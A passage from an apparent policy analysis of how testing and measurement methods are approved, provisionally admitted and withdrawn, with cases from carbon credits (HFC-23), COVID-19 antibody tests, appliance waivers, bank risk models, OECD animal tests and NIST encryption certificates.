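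The CDM gave credits to projects in developing countries that reduced greenhouse-gas emissions. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another gas with the same warming effect. Industrialised countries could buy credits to help meet their own emissions targets. The number of credits a project received was its baseline, the emissions that would have occurred without it, minus its actual emissions. Nobody can observe the baseline of a project that went ahead, so the number of credits depended heavily on the method for estimating it.

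The CDM began with no approved methods and relied mainly on project developers to write them. A developer submitted a draft with a description of a real project that would use it. The public could comment, and outside experts reviewed the draft. A Methodologies Panel then advised the CDM's Executive Board, which approved the method, rejected it or sent it back for changes.

Once the Board approved a method, it published the text, and any developer whose project met the conditions could use it without paying the inventor. Accredited auditors checked each project's plans and, later, its results. Free use spread good methods quickly but gave developers a reason to wait for a competitor to do the expensive work. The Board eventually commissioned some methods itself. The people who drafted a method also had a conflict of interest, since they usually wanted to earn credits with it and a generous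 baseline would earn them more.

Different developers often proposed similar methods, and the Board merged many of them. In 2004 it approved a consolidated method for renewable power plants that supply an electricity grid, combining elements of separate proposals for wind, hydroelectric, geothermal and sugar-cane-waste plants. Merging made projects easier to compare and left developers fewer methods to choose from, but the merged method still allowed some choice. Developers could choose among several calculations, subject to conditions, to estimate how much pollution each unit of grid electricity caused, and could either fix that figure in advance or update it every year.

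The Board also revised methods as problems came up. New projects had to use the latest version after a grace period, but registered projects could normally keep the old one until the end of their crediting period, which often lasted seven years. Developers could therefore invest without fearing a sudden rule change, but projects could keep earning credits under a flawed method for years.

### The waste gas that earned more than the product

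The best-known mistake was in AM0001, the first method the Board approved. The method covered HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto rules, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries generally released the gas into the air, although burning it was cheap.

A factory with a waste rate of 3% produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for every tonne of refrigerant. Burning that gas earned 351 credits (0.03 × 11,700). At an illustrative price of €10 per credit, that was €3,510, far more than it cost to burn the gas and often more than the refrigerant sold for. Halving the waste rate would have cost the factory €1,755 in credits per tonne of refrigerant.

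The Board had foreseen part of the problem. It admitted only factories with an operating history from the early 2000s and gave credits only for production up to each factory's past level. It also capped the waste rate at 3%, or at the factory's own past rate if that was lower. But a factory that could have run below these caps still had a reason to produce up to them.

In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch asked the Board to revise the method, arguing that factories were producing refrigerant and waste gas to earn credits. In 2011 Lambert Schneider, a carbon-market researcher, published an analysis of data from the registered projects. He found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Total refrigerant production also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. Ordinary demand for refrigerant would hardly explain why the waste rate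 followed the crediting rules, though these patterns don't show what any manager intended.

The Board suspended AM0001 in November 2010 and approved a rewritten version a year later. The new version cut the creditable waste rate to 1%, which lowered the maximum credits per tonne of refrigerant from 351 to 117 and removed the reward for letting the rate rise any higher. Existing projects could keep the old version until their crediting periods ended. The EU, the main buyer, acted faster by barring HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system from May 2013.

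The factories gained by changing how much waste gas they produced. This wasn't method shopping, because there was only one method. The measurement of the gas they burned was mostly sound, and an auditor could have confirmed every kilogram. Limiting a regime to a single method therefore doesn't prevent gaming, and it can make the damage worse, because every project that uses the method has the same flaw. Nineteen HFC-23 projects, eleven of them in China, registered under the CDM, and by 2010 they had earned roughly half of all the credits it had issued.

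### Old methods under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism is replacing the CDM, but it doesn't accept CDM methods automatically. Under rules that countries adopted in Glasgow in 2021, a CDM project that moves to the new mechanism could keep its CDM method until the end of its current crediting period or until 31 December 2025, whichever came first. After that it needs a method approved under the new rules.

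The mechanism's Supervisory Body reviews CDM methods and can adopt them with revisions. Developers, governments and other interested parties can also propose new ones. The main change is that a baseline must now be below the emissions expected under business as usual, so a method that only predicted those emissions accurately would set the baseline too high.

This uses twenty years of technical work without repeating every old mistake, but it takes time. The Supervisory Body approved its first method, for landfill gas, in October 2025, less than three months before the deadline for the old ones. A project of another type could have a sound CDM method and still have to wait for a replacement.

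### When variety helps

Having several accepted methods can also be useful, because methods with different faults can check each other. An evaluator who uses only one method may never notice what it misses, but one who sees two methods disagree at least knows that something needs investigating. A company that has learned to satisfy one method may also find it hard to satisfy five others at once.

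Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) make this kind of argument against standardising ESG ratings. They say a single official rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. They also find that existing ratings, though noisy, contain useful information, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and share returns.

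Whether variety helps depends on who sees the results. Suppose the regulator in the factory example receives all five results instead of only the lowest. The following table compares the factory that emits 52 units with a cleaner one that emits 48 and ought to pass:

| Rule | Factory at 52 passes | Factory at 48 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One method, chosen at random | 31% | 69% |
| Factory submits its best result | 84% | 99.7% |
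| Regulator averages all five | 13% | 87% |
| At least three of five must pass | 17% | 83% |
| All five must pass | 0.3% | 16% |

With the same five methods, the test is nearly useless if the factory picks one and much more accurate if the regulator averages them. Requiring factories to pass every method stops almost all violations but also fails most factories that obey the limit. That could be acceptable if a missed violation would be catastrophic and a false alarm only meant more testing. As an everyday rule, it would effectively set a much stricter limit.

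These figures assume that the methods' errors are unrelated. If half of the variance in each method's error came from a shared source, averaging five methods would let the factory at 52 pass 26% of the time instead of 13%. Even an unlimited number of such methods couldn't bring this below 24%, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error. The credit rating agencies' separate models shared such an error before 2008, so an investor who compared their grades would have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

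Averaging also requires methods that are meant to measure the same quantity. If two ESG raters disagree because one considers lobbying and the other doesn't, their average isn't a better measurement of what either rater meant to capture. Publishing the two scores side by side would be more useful. Averaging makes more sense when raters measure the same thing differently, although the rater effect suggests that some of a rater's errors persist across categories.

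The Basel Committee gives another reason for variety. If all banks used the same model, a change in its output could make them all sell the same assets at once, driving down prices and causing further losses. Some diversity therefore makes the financial system more stable, even if it makes no single bank's estimate more accurate. This is a good argument for different banks using different models, but not for letting each bank pick the model that requires the least capital. A supervisor could preserve the diversity by making it hard for a bank to switch models once it has seen the results.

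Other regimes could use the same safeguard by requiring a company to name its method before the test and to report every result, including those from abandoned attempts. But reporting five methods can cost five times as much as reporting one. A regulator could reduce the expense by requiring one common method from every company and a second, which the regulator chooses, from a random sample. For the HFC-23 factories, even a simple comparison of waste rates with and without credits would have been a useful second method, and their own monitoring reports already contained much of the data.

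## Can a method be accepted before the evidence is complete?

Admitting methods quickly lets people base real decisions on untested ones, but slow admission keeps poor methods in use. Factories earned carbon credits under the HFC-23 method for years before the Board of the Clean Development Mechanism rewrote it. By contrast, the OECD adopted the skin-allergy test KeratinoSens about five years after its ring trial.

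The owner of a standard can accept a method provisionally, letting people use it while some evidence is still missing, on the understanding that somebody will supply it later. American bodies have tried this with food analysis, COVID-19 tests and household appliances, and the results depended largely on whether anyone was required to supply the missing evidence.

### First Action and Final Action

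AOAC International is an association of analytical scientists that publishes a handbook of methods for testing food and agricultural products. The handbook's 20th edition contained about 3,000 methods (Food Safety, 2016). Government rules often cite the handbook, and the citations can go out of date. An FDA regulation referred the agency's laboratories to the 1980 edition until the agency revoked the regulation (FDA, 2026). The agency expected no change in its practice because it can name its preferred methods in laboratory manuals.

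AOAC accepts methods in two stages. It first publishes performance requirements, such as the range of concentrations a method has to cover. A panel of volunteer experts then compares data on a method with the requirements and can give the method First Action status, which makes it an official method that laboratories may use. Data from one laboratory can be enough. Mars Cocoa Science's *Analysis of Cocoa Flavanols and Procyanidins (DP 1-10) in Cocoa-Containing Ingredients* (2013) reports that in March 2013 a panel agreed on First Action for a cocoa test validated in only one laboratory.

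The panel then collects evidence from users, normally for about two years. AOAC International's *Guidance on Providing Feedback on AOAC First Action Official Methods of Analysis* covers whether the method still suits the foods it was written for, whether it is safe, whether reference materials are available, and whether users' results agree as closely as the method specifies. For Final Action, the panel also wants evidence that different laboratories can reproduce the results. The developer submits the published text with any changes marked, the panel makes a recommendation, and AOAC's Official Methods Board decides. The Board can also repeal the method.

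The second stage can take much longer than two years. The first four digits of a method's number give the year AOAC adopted it. Method 2021.01, which measures a type of carbohydrate in infant formula, had reached Final Action by May 2024, according to AOAC International (2024). Method 2003.08, for the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, got its panel's recommendation only in April 2024. Older rules had required a trial in several laboratories before its First Action, so the delay was less risky than it sounds. In 2024 AOAC International revised its rules for the panels, partly to set more specific timelines for reviewing methods.

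The 2016 handbook added 57 First Action methods and 22 Final Action methods to the 2012 edition. This suggests that many more methods were entering the first stage than completing the second. The two groups contain different methods, so 22 out of 57 isn't a success rate.

First Action relies on users to report what they find. If few laboratories adopt a method, the panel learns little about it, and a laboratory that gets poor results may go back to its old method without telling anyone. The MCF-7 test might have earned something like First Action on CertiChem's excellent data. Other laboratories would then have used it in work for paying customers, and would have discovered its problems only if they had samples with known answers.

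### Antibody tests in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States was too slow to authorise tests for the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, developed the first authorised test. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) reports that many laboratories could not use it for weeks, and that no other authorised test existed.

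The FDA already had a faster route for emergencies, called emergency use authorisation. A developer has to show only that it is reasonable to believe a test may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. *COVID-19* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, puts a manufacturer's emergency application at 100 to 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval.

On 16 March 2020 the FDA went further and let companies sell antibody tests, which detect the immune response to a past infection, without applying for authorisation. Companies had to validate the tests themselves, notify the agency and warn users that the FDA had not reviewed them. Makers of tests for current infection could also start selling before authorisation, but they had to apply for it within 15 business days.

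Shah and Shuren explained the FDA's reasons for this leniency in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*. Doctors were not supposed to use antibody tests to diagnose current infections, and researchers needed the tests to find out how far the virus had spread. The agency also meant to restrict the tests to laboratories with special expertise, and some of those laboratories did check the manufacturers' claims before choosing a test.

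By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that their tests had FDA approval or could diagnose current infections. MedTech Dive reports that false claims and falsified data were much more common among antibody tests than among tests for current infection.

On 4 May the FDA gave manufacturers of antibody tests ten business days to apply for authorisation, and recommended minimums of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Only 12 tests had been authorised by then. Companies could keep selling a test while the agency reviewed their application.

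The FDA also needed evidence that didn't come from the sellers, so the National Cancer Institute tested the kits on a panel of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. FDA officials, quoted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), said the federal government had never before evaluated tests itself to inform authorisations. By early 2021 the agency had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute evaluated. G2 Intelligence's *First Warning Letters Issued for Improper Marketing of SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Tests* reports that the FDA revoked its authorisation of a Chembio test in June 2020 because the company's own data and an independent evaluation showed more false results than the label stated.

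The FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests by November 2020 and 268 commercial ones by 30 July 2021. The later figure exceeds the number on sale in April 2020 because companies kept adding tests. The agency removed some tests because their makers failed to apply in time, so the total doesn't show how many were inaccurate. The FDA told laboratories to stop using the removed tests and to consider retesting patients, according to AHA's *FDA issues guidance on removed COVID-19 antibody tests*.

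### Why modest errors mattered

As with the test for chemicals that burn skin, most positive results can be wrong when the thing being tested for is rare. If 1% of 10,000 people have had the virus, a test that just meets the FDA's May minimums gives 90 true positives and 495 false ones, so only 15% of the positive results are correct. The following table shows how this percentage changes, with sensitivity fixed at 90%:

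| Share of people infected | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 82% | 96% |

In the spring of 2020, most places were near the top of this table. A person who wrongly believed they had already had the virus might have taken more risks. Shah and Shuren suggested that some people might need a second test. In the 1% example, if the second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, 77% of people who test positive on both have been infected.

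*Seroprevalence of antibodies to SARS‐CoV‐2 in healthcare workers in a nonepidemic region*, a Japanese hospital study, reports an example of this problem. In May 2020, its researchers tested 1,404 blood samples with one of two rapid kits and got 45 positives. They also ran every sample through two laboratory tests, and neither confirmed any of the 45.

Researchers who only want to know how many people have been infected can correct for false results, but they need to know the test's error rates:

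infected share = (positive share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the 1% example, the positive share is 5.85%, so the formula gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%. If the maker claims a false-positive rate of 1% when it is really 5%, researchers who trust the claim will calculate 5.4% and conclude that the virus has spread more than five times as far as it has. The FDA admitted the tests early mainly to help this kind of research, but the research needed the evidence that the policy had stopped requiring.

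The National Cancer Institute's panel could identify bad tests, but a good result on it didn't guarantee that a test was accurate. A test with a false-positive rate of 2% has about a 20% chance of getting all 80 negative samples right. That test would still produce about twice as many false positives as true positives in a population where 1% of people have been infected.

### A deadline needs a reviewer

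Requiring an application from the start would have helped, but the other COVID-19 tests show that it wouldn't have been enough. The FDA examined 125 applications for tests that laboratories had developed to detect current infection, and found design or validation problems in 82. Laboratories could use these tests while they waited for a review. The agency's average review time for all COVID-19 tests rose from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days in December 2021. At the end of September 2021, it was still tolerating the use of 370 tests whose applications it had not reviewed.

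Companies sometimes had a financial reason to finish the process. Few commercial makers of tests for current infection used the early-sale route, but one that did told the Inspector General that insurers wouldn't pay for its test until the FDA authorised it. Authorisation also gave companies some protection against lawsuits.

Critics of the FDA stress the harm that caution can do. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites an estimate that rapid home tests, if available from June 2020, would have prevented 117,000 deaths by the end of the year. Those tests detect current infection, so people who test positive can stay home and avoid infecting others. An early antibody test offered patients much less, which weakens the case for selling it without review.

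### Appliances that the test doesn't fit

The US Department of Energy limits the energy that many appliances may use and prescribes a test for each type. If a new design makes the test impossible to carry out or its results misleading, the department can waive the usual procedure for that product, according to its *Test Procedure Waivers*.

Anyone may petition for a waiver, although manufacturers usually do. Under eCFR's *Petitions for waiver and interim waiver*, the petition must identify the model and the feature that causes the problem, name competitors known to sell similar products, and include any alternative test the petitioner knows of. DOE publishes the petition for comment and can specify a different alternative. The waiver doesn't change the energy limit or the measure of energy use that the limit applies to. DOE can also grant an interim waiver, which lets the manufacturer use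 an alternative test while the petition is pending.

Manufacturers have an interest in a favourable test. In 2016, AHT asked for a waiver for cabinets that could work as ice-cream freezers or refrigerators, and proposed testing them only as freezers. A hypothetical cabinet might use 9 units of energy as a freezer, where the limit is 10, and 5 as a refrigerator, where the limit is 4. It would pass under AHT's proposal despite exceeding the refrigerator limit. DOE took 102 business days to examine AHT's petition and granted only part of it.

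From December 2020, the US Department of Energy (DOE) had 45 business days to answer a manufacturer's request for an interim waiver from a test procedure. If it didn't reply in time, the manufacturer automatically received the waiver and could use its own proposed test. DOE wanted to stop slow reviews from keeping new products off the market. According to its *Test Procedure Interim Waiver Process* (2021), DOE had granted only four of 33 interim waivers from 2016 to 2018 within 45 business days. Under the new rule, the other 29 would have been granted automatically.

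DOE repealed the automatic grant a year later. One of its reasons was a 2021 petition from GE Appliances for certain refrigeration products. DOE discovered only after several exchanges with the company that GE's proposed test left out some of the energy the products would use. DOE refused the interim waiver after 55 business days, and would have missed the deadline if GE hadn't revised its petition. It later granted an interim waiver in the same case. Under the current rule, DOE is to make its "best efforts" to review a request within 90 business days, and a request is no longer approved automatically if DOE doesn't respond.

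Trade associations wanted DOE to keep automatically granting waivers to products that use the same technology as one that already has a waiver. DOE refused because similar technology can be built into quite different designs. A competitor whose product needs the same exception must therefore petition for its own waiver, while a company that already has one can ask DOE to extend it to more of its models. Separate petitions are slow, but they stop a waiver for one product from becoming a general method that other companies can choose whenever it suits them.

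Within a year of granting an interim waiver, DOE must either decide on the full petition or amend the general test to solve the problem. After granting any waiver, it must also propose an amendment to the general test "as soon as practicable" to make the waiver unnecessary. The waiver ends automatically on the day the amended test becomes compulsory. Until then, the manufacturer may use either the test allowed by the waiver or the amended one, but it can't switch back after adopting the amended test.

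These duties don't always produce results on time. In March 2026 the Department of Energy still listed exit-sign waivers from 2018, 2019 and 2020 as in effect. The list also included RefPlus's August 2021 interim waiver for walk-in coolers, with no final decision shown.

### What should end provisional status?

The three schemes distribute the risks and the remaining work differently:

| | First Action | Antibody tests, March 2020 | Appliance waivers |
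|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk of a bad method? | laboratories and their customers | patients and researchers | buyers, through higher energy bills, and competitors |
| What is still owed? | user feedback and results from other laboratories | nothing from the maker to the FDA | a decision on any interim waiver, then a better general test from DOE |
| What ends provisional status? | promotion or repeal by AOAC's Board | authorisation, removal or a change of policy | an amended general test, or withdrawal of the waiver |
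| Does it end automatically? | no | no | yes, but only after DOE amends the test |

Under the March policy, an antibody test could stay on sale indefinitely without its maker supplying any more evidence. To keep bad tests from flooding the market, the FDA would have needed to require applications from the start, have blood samples ready for independent checks, and remove any test whose maker missed the deadline. FDA officials later called the policy "flawed" and said that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed the tests to be sold without review. They also recommended setting up independent evaluation before the next outbreak.

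The worst result for AOAC would be a weak method that stays official because nobody has reported on it. Repealing methods by default on a set date would prevent this. The developer would then have a reason to recruit other laboratories, and the panel would no longer have to prove that a neglected method was bad.

The same default would be unfair for appliances, because DOE is responsible for the next step after it grants a waiver. If the waiver expired before the department had amended the general test, the manufacturer would have to go back to a test that doesn't work for its product. DOE instead needs a fixed date for proposing the amendment, and existing waivers should remain valid if the department misses it. For interim waivers, the 2020 rule put the risk of delay on consumers. A manufacturer that must wait for a review at least has a reason to submit a complete petition with a defensible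 test.

The FDA has since adopted a general policy on tolerating unapproved tests in an emergency. GAO had recommended in 2022 that the agency set conditions for starting and ending such tolerance. Eglovitch (2025) reported the final version in *FDA finalizes guidance on approval of IVDs during public health emergencies*. GAO describes the 2024 draft as providing for periodic reviews and allowing the FDA to adjust how long a policy lasted. Periodic review gives the agency flexibility, but it relies on officials finding time to reconsider old decisions during an emergency. In the last emergency, officials did not start phasing out the unauthorised tests until November 2021.

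## When and how is a method withdrawn?

AOAC reviews its First Action methods before promoting or repealing them. A fully accepted method often has no such review scheduled, so it stays in use until somebody finds a reason to remove it. That reason should also determine what happens to the method's old results, which people may have relied on for decades.

### Five reasons to withdraw a method

The most serious reason to withdraw a method is that its results never supported the conclusions people drew from them. Old results are then as doubtful as new ones, and someone has to find the decisions that relied on them. If the size of the error is known, it may be enough to correct the old results, as EPA tried to do with the T640.

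A sound method may also be replaced by a better one. Its old results can usually stand, since a cadmium reading doesn't become false when laboratories buy a more sensitive instrument. But they can be too coarse for a new purpose, such as checking a stricter limit.

If some companies have learned to game a method, their earlier results and other companies' results may still be valid. An investigator has to work out when the gaming started and who did it, usually with the help of a second method. Letting existing HFC-23 projects keep their old method was hard to defend, because those were the projects under suspicion.

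A method can also be withdrawn because it has become unethical or impractical. EPA stopped using Freon-113 because it damaged the ozone layer, but that was no reason to distrust the measurements laboratories had already made with it. Discarding old results for such reasons can even do harm if companies then have to repeat animal tests.

Finally, a method may have nobody to maintain it. Suppliers stop selling a chemical it requires, or its software no longer runs on current computers, and laboratories improvise. Earlier results are still good, but it is difficult to find out when the problems began.

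### Clocks and hearings

Scheduling regular reviews is the simplest way to make sure somebody looks at a neglected method. ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, when its national members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

NIST applies a stricter time limit to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Laboratories test the modules, and NIST and its Canadian partner issue the certificates. Under a policy in force since February 2017, NIST moves a certificate to a "historical" list five years after the module's most recent validation. A vendor has to act to keep its certificate active, whereas an ISO standard can survive for decades if members keep voting to confirm it. But a fixed time limit is the same for harmless and dangerous methods, so a regime also needs a way to act between reviews.

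EPA can cancel the designation of an individual air monitor under 40 CFR Part 53. It may start the process on the basis of "any available information" that the instruments on sale don't fully meet the requirements, or that the manufacturer has broken a condition of the designation. EPA sends the manufacturer its preliminary finding, with reasons, and publishes a notice. The manufacturer then has 60 days, or longer if EPA agrees, to show that the instrument complies or to start a repair programme.

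During the same 60 days, the manufacturer or any other interested person can ask for a hearing. EPA grants one if the request raises a substantial dispute about the facts. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, and the losing side can appeal to the head of the agency. If EPA still decides to cancel, it takes the instrument off its list, and the manufacturer has 30 days to tell everyone who bought one. This duty lasts only seven years from the designation, so for the T640, designated in July 2016, it ran out in July 2023.

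The procedure protects a manufacturer from losing its market because of a mistaken complaint, and it gives air agencies that own the instrument a chance to object. But EPA does not have to act, as the T640 showed. The ground for cancelling is also narrow, because a monitor that reads high in woodsmoke may still meet the requirements of Part 53 if it would pass the four-site entry test again.

EPA uses a separate procedure when the existing reference method is sound but a better one has appeared. It will ordinarily replace a reference method only with one that is "substantially superior", and it must consider the cost to state and local agencies and the disruption to their monitoring. Manufacturers of existing instruments can comment on the proposal, as anyone can, but they get no individual hearing. When EPA replaces the reference method, it also cancels the equivalent methods based on it,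 since they were accepted only because they agreed with it. The agency then sets a period for replacing the old instruments.

### Automatic tests of banks' models

A bank's trading model can lose its approval without anyone starting a formal case against it. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* lets a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs to cover trading losses. Each trading desk, a group of traders who handle one line of business, must keep passing two tests, and BIS rules require banks to update the results every quarter.

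The first test is backtesting. Each day the model produces a value-at-risk figure, which in the main version is a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an "exception". The bank counts exceptions once using its actual profits and losses and once using hypothetical ones, which assume it made no trades after the previous evening. It then uses the higher count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception.

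An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. For the bank as a whole, the Basel Committee sorts the counts into three zones, each with a multiplier that feeds into the capital requirement. The last two columns below are calculations, which assume that one day's exception doesn't make another more likely:

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses exceed the figure on 2% of days |
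|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

An accurate model falls in the amber zone about one year in nine, so the supervisor raises the capital requirement there but doesn't normally ban the model. Ten exceptions are so unlikely with an accurate model that the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank to use the model.

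A single desk may have up to 12 exceptions in a year against the 1% figure, and up to 30 against a less extreme figure that losses should exceed on 2.5% of days. If it exceeds either limit, it must calculate capital for all its positions by the standardised approach.

The second test, profit-and-loss attribution, measures the effect of simplifications in the risk model. Traders value their positions with a detailed pricing system, but the risk model often uses a simpler version that leaves out some influences on price. The bank calculates each day's hypothetical profit or loss with both systems and compares 250 days of results in two ways.

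One comparison is a rank correlation. The bank ranks the days from worst to best by each system's results and measures how closely the two rankings agree. The other is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The bank calculates the share of days on which each system's result falls below a given amount, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any amount. If the risk model shows losses of more than €1 million on 25 of the 250 days and the pricing system shows them on 50, the shares are 10% and 20%, and the gap at that amount is 0.10.

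| Zone | Rank correlation | Largest gap | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and below 0.09 | keeps its model |
| Amber | anything between green and red | | keeps its model but pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70 | or above 0.12 | moves to the standardised approach |

A desk in the red zone can return to its own model only after it reaches the green zone and has stayed within the exception limits for the past 12 months. If the desks that still qualify account for less than 10% of the bank's capital requirement for market risk, the whole bank loses the right to use internal models for market risk.

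These thresholds catch serious faults but can miss moderate ones. If a risk model understates every gain and loss by 20%, the days keep the same ranking and the correlation is still 1. If results follow a bell-shaped distribution, the largest gap is only about 0.05, well inside the green zone. The value-at-risk figure would also be 20% too low, raising the expected number of exceptions from 2.5 to about 8, but the desk would still have 12 or fewer in about 95% of years. If every desk had the same fault, the bank-wide count would probably be in the amber zone, so the bank would have to hold more capital but could keep using the model.

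Automatic tests also give misleading results when conditions change suddenly. In a financial crisis, many accurate models may fail the tests at once, and moving all the trading desks that use them to another method would raise capital requirements when banks could least afford it. The Basel Committee lets supervisors keep the models in use if banks update them quickly, but only in "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances". The exception is sensible, though supervisors will face pressure to use it whenever several large banks' models fail together.

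The automatic rule works because the bank must already be able to calculate the standardised figure for every desk, so no desk has to stop trading when its own method is withdrawn. A similar rule would be harsher for an air agency, which would have to buy another instrument and train people to use it.

### Deleting the lethal-dose test

The OECD took longer and gave more notice when it deleted Test Guideline 401, its original test for poisoning by mouth. Laboratories gave groups of animals different doses of a chemical to estimate the dose that would kill half of them. The OECD adopted the guideline in May 1981 and revised it in 1987 to cut the number of animals per test from 30 to 20. The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) describes the original test as "scientifically sound" and gives animal welfare as the reason for replacing it.

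Three alternatives to Test Guideline 401 already existed. The fixed dose procedure relies on clear signs of poisoning and doesn't require animals to die. The acute toxic class method uses a few animals at each of several preset doses. In the up-and-down procedure, the laboratory doses one animal at a time, raising the next dose if the animal survives and lowering it if the animal dies. But regulators used Guideline 401 results for several purposes, such as labelling, and the alternatives didn't yet cover all of them.

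The OECD's chemicals committees therefore commissioned a guidance document on what each alternative could and couldn't do, sent out a questionnaire on why regulators needed the data, and planned a meeting of experts on how to revise the alternatives. In June 1999 they agreed in principle that the old guideline could be withdrawn once this work was complete.

By February 2000, the committees had found that the testing of mixtures and some possible legal problems needed more time, and they set later deadlines. Experts reached consensus at a meeting in Paris that August. Nine member countries and industry then commented on the drafts, national coordinators approved revised versions in March 2001, and an American review of the up-and-down procedure's statistics led to some late corrections. The proposal reached the OECD's governing council in November 2001.

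The OECD deleted Test Guideline 401 on 17 December 2002. Under the council's decision, the three revised guidelines had taken effect a year earlier to give laboratories and governments time to learn the new tests.

Regulators would go on accepting a study under Mutual Acceptance of Data if the laboratory could show that the study had started before the deletion, even if the company submitted it years later. Companies often submit studies years after completing them, so a cut-off based on the submission date would have made old animal tests worthless and led to new ones. The exact date of deletion therefore had legal consequences, but the draft decision was inconsistent about it, giving 17 December as the date of deletion and 13 December in the sentence protecting earlier studies.

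A study begun after the deletion was no longer guaranteed acceptance. Countries could still accept it, but any country could refuse and require the company to repeat the work by one of the three alternatives. That risk was not worth taking for a company that wanted to sell a chemical in many countries, so the loss of the guarantee had most of the effect of a ban. The OECD also told non-member countries about the change, since laboratories there used its guidelines too.

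In November 2012 the OECD lengthened its notice period to 18 months. A deleted guideline, or the old version of an updated one, now remains valid for that long after the council's decision.

The OECD keeps the old texts on its page of *Replaced and Deleted Test Guidelines*, with a warning not to use them for new tests. A regulator assessing a chemical may have only a study from the 1980s, and then needs the guideline from that time to judge whether the laboratory followed it.

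### The historical list for encryption

NIST makes a similar distinction between old and new uses, but it leaves more to the user. American and Canadian government agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules certified under the FIPS 140 standard. On 21 September 2026, NIST retired every remaining certificate under the second version, FIPS 140-2 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

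According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the US government approved the third version in March 2019, and NIST began accepting modules for testing under it in September 2020. NIST stopped taking most new applications under the old version a year later and the rest in April 2022. Vendors and agencies had seven and a half years from the approval of the new version to the retirement of the old certificates. NIST describes few of the technical changes as major, so it had no urgent reason to distrust modules that had passed the earlier tests.

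The retired certificates moved to the historical list. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, agencies should not put a module from this list into a new system, but they may keep one in an existing system after assessing the risk. NIST also says there that agencies may buy them for existing systems. But on individual certificates, NIST tells agencies not to include the module in "new procurements", which a cautious buyer could read as ruling out those purchases too.

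NIST uses two labels, historical and revoked, to distinguish a module that passed an old test from one whose validation no longer holds. An official who finds a historical module in a working system has to weigh the risk of using it, but nobody may cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance. A module that relies on another for some of its functions becomes historical when the other one does, even if its own five years aren't up.

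For individual encryption techniques, NIST sets one date for the last applications and another for retiring existing certificates. These examples come from NIST's transition tables:

| Technique | Last date for new applications | Existing certificates become historical |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures under an old version of the RSA rules | 31 August 2020 | 1 September 2020 |
| Key agreement under the older versions of one NIST publication | 31 December 2020 | 1 July 2022 |
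| RSA key agreement under the first version of another | 31 December 2020 | not because of this change |

Key agreement is how two computers settle on a secret key. The method in the second row caused trouble because many modules used it. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022), from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, advised cloud companies on what to do about the many modules that became historical on 1 July 2022.

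NIST also retired Triple-DES, an old encryption technique, in a way that kept existing data readable. From the start of 2024, modules certified under FIPS 140-3 could no longer use it as an approved way to encrypt, but they could still use it to decrypt. Otherwise, agencies could have lost access to files they had encrypted under the earlier rules.

A long transition helps only if replacements arrive in time. NIST warned early on that buyers might have a limited choice of FIPS 140-3 modules for several years, and in 2022 it reported a significant backlog of applications. In early December 2026 its active list held 771 certificates. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that only 23 of 854 validation records covered either of two new techniques designed to resist quantum attacks. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released both techniques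 in April 2025 but received its certificate about 19 months later. Even then, customers who use the library as part of another product must wait for the supplier to issue a new version. The time needed to replace a method therefore includes the work of everyone between the testing laboratory and the final user.

### Matching bullets by their lead

The problem with the FBI's comparative bullet-lead analysis was what people had concluded from the results. Police usually link a bullet to a gun by the scratches the barrel leaves. If they had no gun, or the bullet was too damaged, the FBI could compare the bullet's chemical composition with that of cartridges found in a suspect's possession. Law enforcement had used such comparisons since the 1960s.

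An FBI examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured seven elements in the lead, including arsenic, antimony and copper. If the amounts were close enough, the examiner called the bullets "analytically indistinguishable" and usually testified that they probably came from the same source. Some examiners went further and linked a crime-scene bullet to a particular box.

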